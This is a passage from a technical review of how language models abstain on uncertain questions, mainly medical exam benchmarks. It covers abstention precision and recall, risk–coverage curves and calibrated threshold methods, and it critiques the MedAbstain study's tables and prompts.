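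*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes the more radical objection that better benchmarks may reduce some hallucinations but cannot remove their cause. It argues that a language model cannot detect when its answer lacks a basis, and so cannot determine when to abstain. On this view, the model reproduces "I don't know" like any other phrase, when the context resembles its training data. The claim that models cannot detect unfounded answers is too strong. GPT-4o's token probabilities separated right from wrong MedQA answers with an AUROC of 0.87, which would be impossible if the model carried no information about its own errors.

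The *Nature* paper has more evidence against this objection. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring, and on 1.5% when told always to give its best guess. Its correct answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its errors from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 6 of the roughly 62 extra answers per 100 questions were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. The objection still applies to confident wrong answers, because rewarding abstention below a confidence threshold doesn't affect answers above it.

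### Why the abstention rate is not enough

An instruction reduced GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5% without changing what the model had learned. Even under one fixed instruction, the rate doesn't show which questions the model skipped.

Two hypothetical models take the same 100-question exam. Each would get 30 questions wrong if it had to answer them all, and each abstains on 20. The selective model abstains on 18 questions it would have got wrong and 2 it would have got right. It makes 12 mistakes in the other 80, an error rate of 15%. The random model abstains on 20 questions chosen at random, which on average include 6 of the 30 it would have got wrong. That leaves an average of 24 mistakes in 80 answers, or 30%, the same error rate as if it had answered every question.

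Abstention precision and abstention recall describe the difference. Precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted, and recall is the share of questions warranting abstention on which the model abstained. The table also includes a model that never abstains.

| | Selective | Random | Never abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 68 / 12 / 20 | 56 / 24 / 20 | 70 / 30 / 0 |
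| Abstention precision | 90% | 30% | undefined |
| Abstention recall | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Error rate among answers | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Score at c = 0 | 68 | 56 | 70 |
| Score at c = 4 | 20 | −40 | −50 |
| Score at c = 9 | −40 | −160 | −200 |

The model that never abstains ranks first by accuracy but last when the penalty for wrong answers is 4. At a penalty of 9, even the selective model would score higher by leaving the whole exam blank, because its 85% success rate is below the 90% threshold for answering.

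Precision and recall should be reported together, because a model can reach 100% recall by abstaining on every question, or 100% precision by abstaining only once, on a question it would certainly get wrong. Precision should also be compared with the model's ordinary error rate, which is the precision of random abstention. A precision of 30% is no better than random for these models, but it would be far better than random for a model that is wrong 5% of the time.

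To find out which abstentions were warranted on ordinary exam questions, the tester has to rerun the exam without the abstention option and see which of the skipped questions the model gets wrong. The result is a little uncertain if the model samples its replies at random. If the tester has made questions unanswerable, every abstention on them is warranted, provided they really are unanswerable. MedAbstain needed a human check to confirm this.

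### Error against coverage

An abstention option gives one result per model, such as the selective model's 15% error rate on 80% of the questions. A confidence score lets the tester vary the threshold for answering. The tester ranks the answers from most to least confident, keeps the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and calculates the error rate among the kept answers each time. Plotting this error rate, often called selective risk, against coverage, the share of answers kept, gives a risk–coverage curve.

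For a model that gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, every curve ends at 30% error when coverage reaches 100%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat at 30%. If every right answer ranks above every wrong one in confidence, the curve stays at zero up to 70% coverage and then climbs. This ideal curve is at 12.5% when coverage is 80%, so the selective model's 15% is close to the best any ranking could achieve.

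Researchers summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. In this example, the AURC is 0.30 for the flat curve and about 0.05 for the ideal one. The area depends on accuracy as well as on the ranking, so a model can improve its AURC just by making fewer mistakes. This makes AURC a poor way to compare how well different models recognise their errors, though it is fair for comparing confidence measures on one model.

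The curve also prevents the common mistake of judging a model by coverage alone. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not count low coverage as a failure unless the error rate is reported beside it. A model that answers half as many questions may be overcautious, or it may have skipped exactly the questions it would have got wrong.

### Rules applied from outside the model

An engineer can choose a point on the curve and withhold every answer whose uncertainty is above the corresponding threshold, instead of relying on the model to abstain. But the curve comes from a limited number of questions, and a threshold that looked safe on those may have done so by chance.

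Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, give a simple procedure for this:

1. Run the model on calibration questions with known answers, and record each answer's uncertainty and whether it was wrong.
2. Take a list of candidate thresholds, fixed in advance.
3. For each threshold, count the answers with uncertainty below it and the errors among them. From these, compute an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is unlikely to exceed.
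4. Use the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target error rate. If there is none, report that the target is out of reach.

Suppose 200 calibration answers fall below a threshold and 10 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% upper bound is a little over 8%. With 20 answers and 1 error the observed rate is again 5%, and the bound is about 22%. A shortage of calibration questions therefore makes the system abstain more, even if the model is good. Trying many thresholds also makes it likelier that one will pass by luck, so each has to pass a stricter test. (The paper's proof includes this correction, but its printed algorithm leaves it out.)

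The user gets one answer or none, rather than the several options a conformal prediction set would give, and the guarantee concerns the error rate among the answers given. Because this rate is an average, the guarantee is weaker than the payoff threshold derived above. For example, 60 answers with a 95% chance of being right and 40 with a 60% chance have a combined expected error rate of 19%, which meets a 20% target. With a penalty of 4, however, each of the 40 weaker answers loses a point on average, so the system should have withheld them.

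### Abstaining according to how a consensus formed

Any threshold needs an uncertainty score, and agreement between repeated answers doesn't work as one when all the answers contain the same mistake. *Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026) presents ProbeGuard, a method for this case. It works on top of an existing question-answering system that imitates a panel of eight experts using eight replies from one small model, Qwen3-8B in the main tests.

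The underlying system asks the model for eight answers with reasons. If they differ, it searches a medical library for documents on the disputed points, shows the model these documents and the earlier answers, and asks for eight new answers. It stops when all eight agree or after eight rounds. Agreement at that point is nearly worthless as evidence, because the system kept asking for new answers until they agreed. The prompt for later rounds also includes an instruction to answer "towards lower entropy", meaning to converge.

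ProbeGuard decides whether to release the final answer as follows:

1. If the eight answers never became unanimous, it abstains.
2. If they disagreed at first and agreed later, it scores the question by the average agreement over the rounds. A majority of five, then six, then eight out of eight gives 0.79.
3. If they agreed from the start, it compares the reasons. A separate language program takes the concluding claim of each reply and estimates whether the claims imply one another. Replies that reach one answer for unrelated reasons get a low score.
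4. For these immediately unanimous questions it also looks for counter-evidence. The model writes search queries meant to undermine its answer, reads what they turn up and answers eight more times, with instructions to change its mind only if the evidence warrants it. The share of replies that keep the original answer is the "keep rate", which ProbeGuard adds to the score for the reasons after putting both on a common scale.
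5. It sets separate thresholds for the questions in steps 2 and 3, using a statistical test on calibration questions much like Dong and Shinnou's.

On MedQA, the answers to 746 questions (59%) were unanimous from the start, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder set, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Counter-evidence overturned 14.0% of the wrong MedQA answers and 4.2% of the right ones. The documents' content seems to be responsible, since irrelevant documents overturned only 1.0% of the wrong answers and the instruction alone overturned none. But there were far more right answers than wrong ones, so counter-evidence overturned about 27 right answers and only 14 wrong ones. A system that abstained whenever counter-evidence changed the majority answer would have an abstention precision of about a third and a recall of 14%.

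The full method does better by also using the scores for the reasons. With a target error rate of 15%, it answered 55% of the immediately unanimous MedQA questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Scaled to all 746 questions, it would withhold about 333 answers, about 63 of them wrong. It would therefore catch a respectable 63% of the wrong answers, but four out of five withheld answers would be right.

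The 15% target is also easy to meet, since only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong and answering every one of these questions would have met it. ProbeGuard withheld almost half of the answers largely because it had too few calibration questions to show that the error rate was below the target. With 875 more calibration questions from the same source, it answered 89% of the questions. At a stricter target of 10%, it answered 22% even with the larger calibration set.

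Simpler scores nearly match ProbeGuard's combined score. Across all MedQA questions, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.696, compared with 0.681 for the entropy of the first eight answers. On the medical questions in MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, the AUROCs were 0.704 and 0.703. Answer entropy is always zero on the unanimous questions, so it can't distinguish between them. On those questions, the average log-probability of the model's written reply reached 0.680, compared with 0.685 for checking the reasons and searching for counter-evidence. The search takes a median of 114 seconds per question, longer than producing the answers did. Adding log-probability to the other two signals raised the AUROC to 0.730, so the extra work does help.

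The guarantee assumes that calibration questions and later questions are independent draws from the same source. When the researchers pooled calibration questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, the method could not certify any answers. A hospital would have to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate as they changed. All the tests used multiple-choice questions and models of about 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

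### Conformal abstention

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how often the system should answer. Their method then calculates how often those answers should be right.

Suppose the user wants answers to 80% of questions and has 300 questions for calibration. As with conformal sets, the threshold is the score in position ⌈301 × 0.8⌉, which is the 241st smallest of the 300 uncertainty scores. The uncertainty score of a new question from the same source then has at least an 80% chance of being at or below the threshold. The system answers if it is and abstains otherwise.

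The error rate follows from Bayes' rule:

P(right | answered) = P(answered | right) × P(right) / P(answered).

In the earlier example, the selective model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. It answered 80, including 68 of those 70, so the formula gives (68/70) × 0.70/0.80 = 0.85, which matches its 15% error rate. For the random model, the formula gives 0.80 × 0.70/0.80 = 0.70, so abstaining doesn't improve its accuracy. The actual method uses a slightly lower first factor to allow for the limited sample, but it treats the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its true accuracy. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 70%, that estimate could easily be 5 points off, so the guarantee on correctness is less firm than the guarantee on how often the system answers.

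The "geometry" in the title refers to the uncertainty score. A language model processes text in layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers representing the text so far. Part of each layer, the MLP block, is thought to store much of the model's factual knowledge. Xu and colleagues measure how much these blocks contribute to the list, how much the list's direction changes from layer to layer, and whether it ends up closer to the direction typical of questions the model answers correctly or of those it answers incorrectly. A small separate program, trained on questions with known answers, uses these measurements to correct the token probabilities.

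With Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, the corrected score beat eight other measures on all six general question sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.60 for perplexity. On CommonsenseQA, whose multiple-choice format is closer to a medical exam, AUROC rose only from 0.71 to 0.72. When the system answered, it was right 75.0% of the time on average, which is far too low for a clinic, though a better model would do better. The tests included no medical questions, and the score can't be used with closed models because computing it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

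All these methods assume that future questions resemble the calibration questions. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, drop that assumption and adjust the threshold after every question, using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user. When an answer turns out wrong, the method gives less weight to every threshold that would have allowed it. The error rate may exceed its target at first, but the excess shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions. The method suits trivia, on which they tested it, better than medicine. A patient often can't tell whether a diagnosis was right until much later, and the first patients could get more wrong answers than the target allows while the system learns.

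## What adding an abstention option does

A confidence threshold is a rule outside the model that withholds its low-confidence answers. In MedAbstain, Machcha and colleagues test the simpler approach of adding an abstention option to the answer list and letting the model choose.

### How MedAbstain works

Machcha and colleagues took 1,007 questions from MedQA and 1,000 from AMBOSS, 200 from each of its five difficulty levels. They prepared four versions of every question:

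- the original question
- the original question with an abstention option at a random place in the list
- an altered question, from which GPT-4.1-mini has deleted the most informative clue
- the altered question with an abstention option

In the chlamydia case, adding the option might turn the list into chlamydia, "Abstain", lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis. The patient's history stays the same, so any change in the answers should come from the new option or from the shift in letters it causes. Here lupus moves from B to C, and some models favour particular letters. When the option is placed at random, the correct answer gets a new letter in about half of the questions.

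The main results cover four GPT models that OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, and 18 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families. All are far behind the leading models of December 2026. Each model answered with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and with and without four worked examples. Machcha and colleagues used 30% of the questions to calibrate conformal sets with a 90% coverage target. The results come from the remaining 705 MedQA and 700 AMBOSS questions.

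### Results on unaltered questions

The two tables compare results on the original questions with results on the same questions plus the abstention option, for models that received neither worked examples nor an instruction to reason. In each cell, the first figure is without the option and the second is with it. The abstention rate applies only to questions with the option.

MedQA:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | LAC set size | APS set size | Abstention rate (%) |
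|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 → 35.6 | 4.03 → 4.68 | 4.29 → 4.70 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6 → 59.4 | 2.66 → 3.05 | 3.44 → 3.61 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1 → 68.7 | 2.32 → 2.70 | 3.36 → 4.19 | 2.7 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.5 → 45.8 | 3.40 → 3.67 | 3.80 → 4.03 | 0.4 |
| Phi-4 | 69.1 → 67.0 | 2.06 → 2.50 | 2.90 → 2.94 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.6 → 26.0 | 4.38 → 5.32 | 4.84 → 5.87 | 8.9 |
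| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9 → 37.3 | 4.05 → 4.92 | 4.35 → 5.06 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.0 → 37.4 | 3.89 → 5.05 | 3.74 → 4.91 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3 → 38.1 | 3.26 → 4.59 | 3.56 → 4.43 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1 → 54.8 | 2.89 → 3.43 | 3.18 → 4.11 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.3 → 16.8 | 4.37 → 4.98 | 4.61 → 5.30 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 → 31.3 | 4.19 → 4.95 | 4.05 → 5.35 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0 → 47.7 | 2.80 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 4.25 | 8.6 |
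| Qwen3-8B | 59.5 → 52.9 | 3.06 → 3.61 | 3.62 → 4.17 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8 → 37.2 | 2.93 → 4.44 | 3.42 → 4.62 | 22.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7 → 37.9 | 4.15 → 4.77 | 3.99 → 5.31 | 2.6 |
| MedGemma-4B | 52.6 → 49.9 | 3.39 → 4.29 | 3.53 → 4.35 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 54.0 → 41.0 | 3.80 → 4.21 | 4.24 → 4.90 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.2 → 46.1 | 3.51 → 4.04 | 3.96 → 4.60 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.7 → 66.0 | 2.54 → 2.95 | 4.32 → 4.99 | 0.0 |
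| GPT-4.1 | 82.1 → 80.0 | 1.94 → 2.05 | 4.55 → 5.63 | 0.0 |

AMBOSS (the paper leaves four abstention rates blank):

| Model | Accuracy (%) | LAC set size | APS set size | Abstention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.7 → 26.7 | 4.84 → 5.58 | 4.99 → 5.42 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.0 → 48.6 | 3.85 → 4.39 | 4.16 → 4.23 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 → 55.7 | 3.25 → 3.61 | 3.89 → 4.33 | blank |
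| Phi-4-mini | 40.1 → 38.0 | 3.88 → 4.54 | 4.44 → 4.82 | blank |
| Phi-4 | 55.0 → 55.3 | 3.31 → 4.24 | 3.46 → 4.46 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3 → 16.9 | 5.14 → 6.10 | 5.56 → 6.54 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 → 27.6 | 4.85 → 5.74 | 5.55 → 6.54 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.3 → 29.7 | 4.77 → 5.81 | 5.04 → 6.04 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4 → 34.3 | 3.85 → 5.29 | 4.41 → 5.31 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.9 → 48.0 | 3.67 → 5.14 | 3.80 → 5.33 | 14.3 |
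| Qwen3-0.6B | 21.7 → 14.3 | 4.96 → 5.92 | 5.59 → 6.06 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.1 → 26.9 | 4.76 → 5.57 | 5.05 → 6.04 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.3 → 39.4 | 3.99 → 5.28 | 4.15 → 5.20 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 → 45.3 | 3.73 → 4.78 | 4.19 → 5.02 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.7 → 32.3 | 4.17 → 5.33 | 4.37 → 5.47 | 23.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1 → 31.0 | 4.92 → 5.66 | 5.50 → 6.45 | blank |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.7 → 55.1 | 3.68 → 4.23 | 4.60 → 4.54 | 0.4 |
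| MedGemma-4B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 4.51 → 5.58 | 5.03 → 5.33 | blank |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 45.3 → 40.0 | 3.86 → 4.43 | 5.02 → 5.85 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.4 → 40.9 | 4.07 → 4.76 | 4.58 → 5.40 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 → 63.6 | 3.01 → 3.57 | 4.94 → 5.57 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4 → 74.4 | 2.41 → 2.72 | 5.10 → 6.01 | 0.0 |

Accuracy fell in 40 of these 43 comparisons, by a median of 2.7 points. LAC sets grew in all 43, by a median of 0.62 options on MedQA and 0.85 on AMBOSS. APS sets grew in all but one.

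Abstention rates varied mainly by model family. Every Qwen model abstained on at least 7.6% of the questions, and two abstained on more than a third. No other model had a recorded rate above 2.7%.

### Set size and the added label

Machcha and colleagues conclude that an abstention option "consistently increases model uncertainty", though they acknowledge exceptions among the closed models. Their evidence is that the conformal sets get larger. But the option also adds a label, so a set can grow by one without the model becoming any less sure of the medical answer.

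In the earlier worked example of LAC sets, the model gave four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and the set included the first three because each had at least the threshold probability of 0.12. Suppose an added abstention option takes 40% of the probability on every question and the other options share the rest in the same proportions as before. Their probabilities drop to 0.33, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.03. The correct answers to the calibration questions also lose 40% of their probability, so the threshold falls from 0.12 to 0.072. The set still includes the same three medical options, along with the abstention option at 0.40. It has grown from three options to four, even though the model ranks the diagnoses exactly as it did before.

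Since the abstention option can add at most one to each set, the published averages put limits on what happened to the medical options. Machcha and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their tables:

| Model and setting | LAC set size | Total change | Change due to medical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, AMBOSS, step-by-step prompt | 5.71 → 6.71 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMBOSS, step-by-step prompt | 3.09 → 3.61 | +0.52 | −0.48 to +0.52 |
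| Qwen2.5-7B, AMBOSS, no reasoning prompt | 3.85 → 5.29 | +1.45 | +0.45 to +1.45 |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA, no reasoning prompt | 1.94 → 2.05 | +0.11 | −0.89 to +0.11 |

GPT-4.1-nano shows most clearly how a longer list of options can look like greater uncertainty. Its sets apparently contained every option, both with and without the abstention option. On AMBOSS, its sets averaged 5.71 options without abstention. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have the same average and no model has a higher one, so 5.71 is almost certainly the average number of options in an AMBOSS question. On MedQA, where questions have five options, adding abstention raised GPT-4.1-nano's average set size from 5.00 to 6.00.

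It is unclear whether the number of medical options in Llama-3.1-8B's sets rose, fell or stayed the same. The same is true of most models. Across the 43 comparisons in the two large tables, LAC sets grew by more than one option only 10 times, and APS sets only 9 times.

Another problem with APS is that its sets for GPT-4.1 held 4.55 of the five options on average, even though the model answered 82% of the MedQA questions correctly. The plain APS rule produces such large sets when a model is very confident and sometimes wrong. If the first choice has a probability of 99.9%, all the other options have APS scores between 99.9% and 100%. The threshold has to fall in that narrow range to include the correct answer when the first choice is wrong, and a threshold there includes nearly every other option too. Adding a label to sets that are almost full makes them larger by about one, and GPT-4.1's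 grew by 1.09.

Qwen2.5-7B is different. The extra label can add at most 1 to the average set size, so an increase of 1.45 means that the sets also gained at least 0.45 medical options on average. This doesn't prove that the model became less able to tell the diagnoses apart, because an abstention option that receives probability unevenly can also add medical options to the sets.

Suppose the abstention option receives 90% of the probability on one question in five and none on the rest. On the affected fifth, the correct answer has a probability of at most 10%. The sets must still contain the correct answer 90% of the time, so the cut-off must fall enough to include about half of these answers. If it falls to 4%, the option with a probability of 5% in the worked example will enter the set even on questions where the abstention option has no probability.

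This effect should be strongest in models that abstain often. The MedQA results fit that pattern, since the three models whose LAC sets grew by more than one (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B) all abstained on at least 19% of the questions. The link between abstention and set size is partly built into the method, because the calibration step treats probability on the abstention option as probability on a wrong answer and enlarges the sets to compensate.

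Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison on general question datasets. They added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question, always as wrong answers. The two new options could have enlarged the prediction sets by two, but the average size rose by at most 0.47. It rose in 12 of 17 open models and fell slightly in the other five. The models rarely chose "I don't know". The highest average rate was 2.5%, for Yi-6B, which also had the largest growth in set size. Adding an option therefore does not necessarily make the sets much larger. The model also has to assign the new option some probability, as the Qwen models in MedAbstain evidently did.

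Machcha and colleagues could settle the matter with data they must already have. They would need to report how many sets contain the abstention option and the average number of medical options per set. They could also remove the abstention option's probability, rescale the others to add up to 100%, and rebuild the sets. If these matched the sets from the original questions, the model's uncertainty about the medical options would not have changed. A new experiment could add an obviously wrong medical option in place of the abstention option, to show the effect of an extra label unrelated to abstaining.

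The same problem affects the paper's finding that adding an abstention option raises uncertainty far more than deleting a clue. Deleting a clue leaves the number of options unchanged, so only adding an abstention option raises uncertainty automatically.

### A prompt that discourages abstention

The basic MedAbstain prompt states that "only one of these options is correct" and asks the model to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". It does not explain when to abstain. On an unaltered exam question, the correct option is always a medical one, so a model that follows these instructions literally should never abstain.

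The wording closely resembles a prompt that Ye and colleagues used. They added the two extra options to make the questions harder and measure uncertainty more finely, not to test whether models abstain at the right time, so the wording did no harm there. In MedAbstain, it makes a low abstention rate ambiguous, because the model may be overconfident or may be following the instruction to pick an answer. Instructions like this can have a large effect. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told always to give its best guess.

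The worked examples also discourage abstention. For unaltered questions, Machcha and colleagues added an "Abstain" option to each example but kept the original answer as the correct one, so the model saw four questions in a row where abstaining was an option but was wrong. On MedQA without a reasoning prompt, the examples lowered the abstention rate in nine of the ten Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, and Qwen3-14B's from 22.2% to 1.3%.

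With the examples, Qwen3-14B's accuracy also rose from 47.8% to 63.6%, even without an abstention option. Without the examples, it had scored below the much smaller Qwen3-4B. It may have had trouble with the answer format. If so, some of its original abstentions may have had little to do with the medical content of the questions.

The step-by-step prompt contradicts itself by instructing the model to explain its reasoning and then stating that it only needs to output the option. The scoring program reads a single token as the answer, so a model that starts with an explanation may not have given its answer by then. This could be why GPT-4.1-nano's MedQA accuracy drops from 54% with the basic prompt to 25% with the step-by-step one, not far above the 20% expected from random guessing.

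### Every abstention counts as an error

MedAbstain keeps the original answer as the only correct one, so an abstention lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does. If accuracy drops when the abstention option is added, the model may have made more mistakes, or it may have declined to answer questions it would otherwise have got right.

When Qwen2.5-7B was given the option to abstain on MedQA, it abstained on 38.2% of the questions and answered 61.6% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 54.3% to 38.1%, but its wrong answers also fell, from 45.7 to 23.7 per 100 questions. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one point, and abstaining scored zero, its score would rise from 8.5 to 14.3 per 100 questions.

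Qwen3-14B shows no such benefit. It abstained on 22.2% of questions, and its accuracy over all questions fell from 47.8% to 37.2%. It was right on 47.9% of the questions it answered, as one would expect if it had chosen which questions to skip at random. Accuracy over all questions fell for both models, so readers also need the abstention rate to see that the option helped only one of them.

### The GPT models' zero abstentions

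According to the tables, none of the four GPT models ever abstained. They gave about 22,500 answers to the unaltered questions alone, across both question sets and all four ways of prompting.

The models may really have behaved this way. The prompt discourages abstention, and several open models abstained on less than 1% of the questions under the same conditions. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* reports that leading models rarely abstain even when the tester hides the question. But a model that rarely abstains still abstains sometimes, and the MedAbstain tables give several reasons to suspect a recording error.

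The tables also list an abstention rate of 0.0000 for GPT models on the versions without an abstention option. For open models, those cells are blank or contain a dash. The zeros could therefore be default values rather than measured rates.

GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with zero abstentions. Adding the option to MedQA lowered it from 54.0% to 41.0%, a net loss of 92 correct answers out of 705. If the model never abstained, it must have switched from the correct answer to a wrong medical option in at least 92 cases. The change of letters could have caused some of these switches, but it affected every model, and the seven open models that abstained on less than 3% of the questions lost at most 2.7 points. Unrecorded abstentions would be a simpler explanation. The other three GPT models lost about 2 points each, so a true abstention rate at or near zero is more plausible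 for them.

Other entries in the tables are clearly wrong or at least doubtful. With the step-by-step prompt and no worked examples, GPT-4.1's accuracy on MedQA appears to rise from 71.2% to 84.4% when it gets the abstention option. But the accuracy and both set sizes for the original questions match those for the altered questions to four decimal places. Somebody probably copied the results for the altered questions into the wrong column, since the same model scored 83.6% on the original questions with worked examples. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have similar duplicate entries.

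The problems extend beyond the GPT models to Qwen3-32B, which appears only in a separate comparison of reasoning modes. With its thinking mode off, its average set size on AMBOSS is exactly 1.00, with or without the abstention option, and its accuracy is about 16% to 17%. Sets that contain only the model's first choice can't include the correct answer more often than the model gets it right, so they fall far short of the 90% target. The MedAbstain tables omit how often the sets contained the correct answer, a figure that Ye and colleagues published for their own sets and that would have revealed this failure at once.

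The zeros are therefore weak evidence that GPT models do not abstain. The abstention option's position is random, so its letter changes from question to question, and a program that failed to track it would miss the abstentions. Readers could check the zeros only if Machcha and colleagues published the letter each model chose and the letter of the abstention option for each question.

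## Whether models abstain when they are uncertain

Machcha and colleagues conclude from MedAbstain that abstention rises with uncertainty, but their evidence comes from averages over whole question sets. A doctor who relied on a model's abstentions would need the model to abstain on the particular questions it is unsure about.

### Three levels of agreement

Abstention and uncertainty can go together in three ways:

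- **Across models:** models that are more uncertain on average abstain more often.
- **Across versions of a test:** a model abstains more often on the version that makes it more uncertain.
- **Question by question:** within one version of a test, a model abstains more often on the questions it is more uncertain about.

Only the question-by-question pattern suggests that a model acts on its own uncertainty. In this invented example, two models take two versions of a 100-question exam:

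| Model and version | Uncertain questions | Abstentions | Abstentions on uncertain questions | Abstentions on confident questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 20 | 10 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| A, harder | 40 | 20 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| B, original | 50 | 30 | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| B, harder | 70 | 40 | 28 of 70 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |

Model B is more uncertain than model A and abstains more, and both models are more uncertain and abstain more on the harder version. Across the four rows, the correlation between uncertain questions and abstentions is 0.99. But within each row, the model abstains just as often when confident as when uncertain, so its abstentions don't show which questions it is unsure about.

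In MedAbstain, uncertainty and abstention are only weakly related even across models. Among the 17 open models in the MedQA table, the rank correlation between LAC set size without the abstention option and abstention rate with it is only 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few models. Qwen2.5-7B had smaller sets than Gemma-3-4B (3.26 options against 4.15) but abstained about 15 times as often.

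Testing question by question whether models abstain when they are uncertain requires a confidence score for each question, measured without the abstention option. When the option is included, any probability the model gives it lowers the total for the other answers, so abstention would automatically coincide with low confidence in those answers. Machcha and colleagues ran every question with and without the option, so they could do this test with their existing results.

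### Confidence and abstention on single questions

The most careful experiment of this kind, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), used general knowledge questions, not medical ones. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first answered them without the option to abstain. The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o gave each chosen answer, then rescaled these probabilities to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

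GPT-4o then received the same 1,000 questions with abstention as a fifth option. The new prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and advised the model that it was better to be "safe than sorry".

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first round helped predict which ones. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the chance of abstaining was about 12 points lower. At a confidence of 77%, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer.

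Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o was just avoiding questions that looked hard. They measured each question's difficulty by running GPT-4o on it 20 times with the options shuffled. They also measured the question's topic, its wording, and how well documents from a search matched it. All of these predicted abstention far less well than confidence did, which is good evidence that abstention and confidence agree on individual questions.

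The agreement is loose, though. On a scale where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction, confidence scored 0.106. The abstentions also did little to improve the answers that remained:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the option | 63.7 | 36.3 | – | 63.7% |
| With the option | 30.0 | 13.4 | 56.6 | 69.1% |

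GPT-4o gave 33.7 fewer right answers and 22.9 fewer wrong ones when it could abstain. If abstentions account for the whole change, its abstention precision (the share of abstentions that replaced wrong answers) was about 40%. Random abstention would have given 36%.

This result is surprisingly poor, because GPT-4o's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. The scores were a much better guide to its errors than its abstentions were. If an engineer had ignored the abstentions and withheld the 56.6% of answers with the lowest confidence, about 94% of the remaining answers would have been right, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

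A second kind of confidence may be part of the explanation. In a separate step, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its first-round answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention after the researchers took the probabilities into account. The prompt may also have contributed, because it allowed the model to pick the fifth option either when it didn't know the answer or when it believed that no answer was correct.

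Gemma 3 27B and large models from DeepSeek and Qwen showed similar patterns. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, even with the cautious prompt. The findings therefore apply to models that abstain fairly readily.

### Evidence from medical questions

For *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge*, Avnat, Levy and colleagues (2025) generated about 105,000 short questions from a database of published medical findings. Numerical questions ask for the range of a quantity, such as how common a symptom is in a disease. Semantic questions ask the model to pick, for example, the most common symptoms from a list. Every question includes the option "I do not know".

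The researchers gave about 24,500 of the questions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024. Both models answered nearly all the semantic questions and got about 68% right. They differed more on the 22,000 numerical questions, where Claude answered 63.7% and got 61.3% of those right, while GPT-4 answered 96.4% and got 56.7% of those right.

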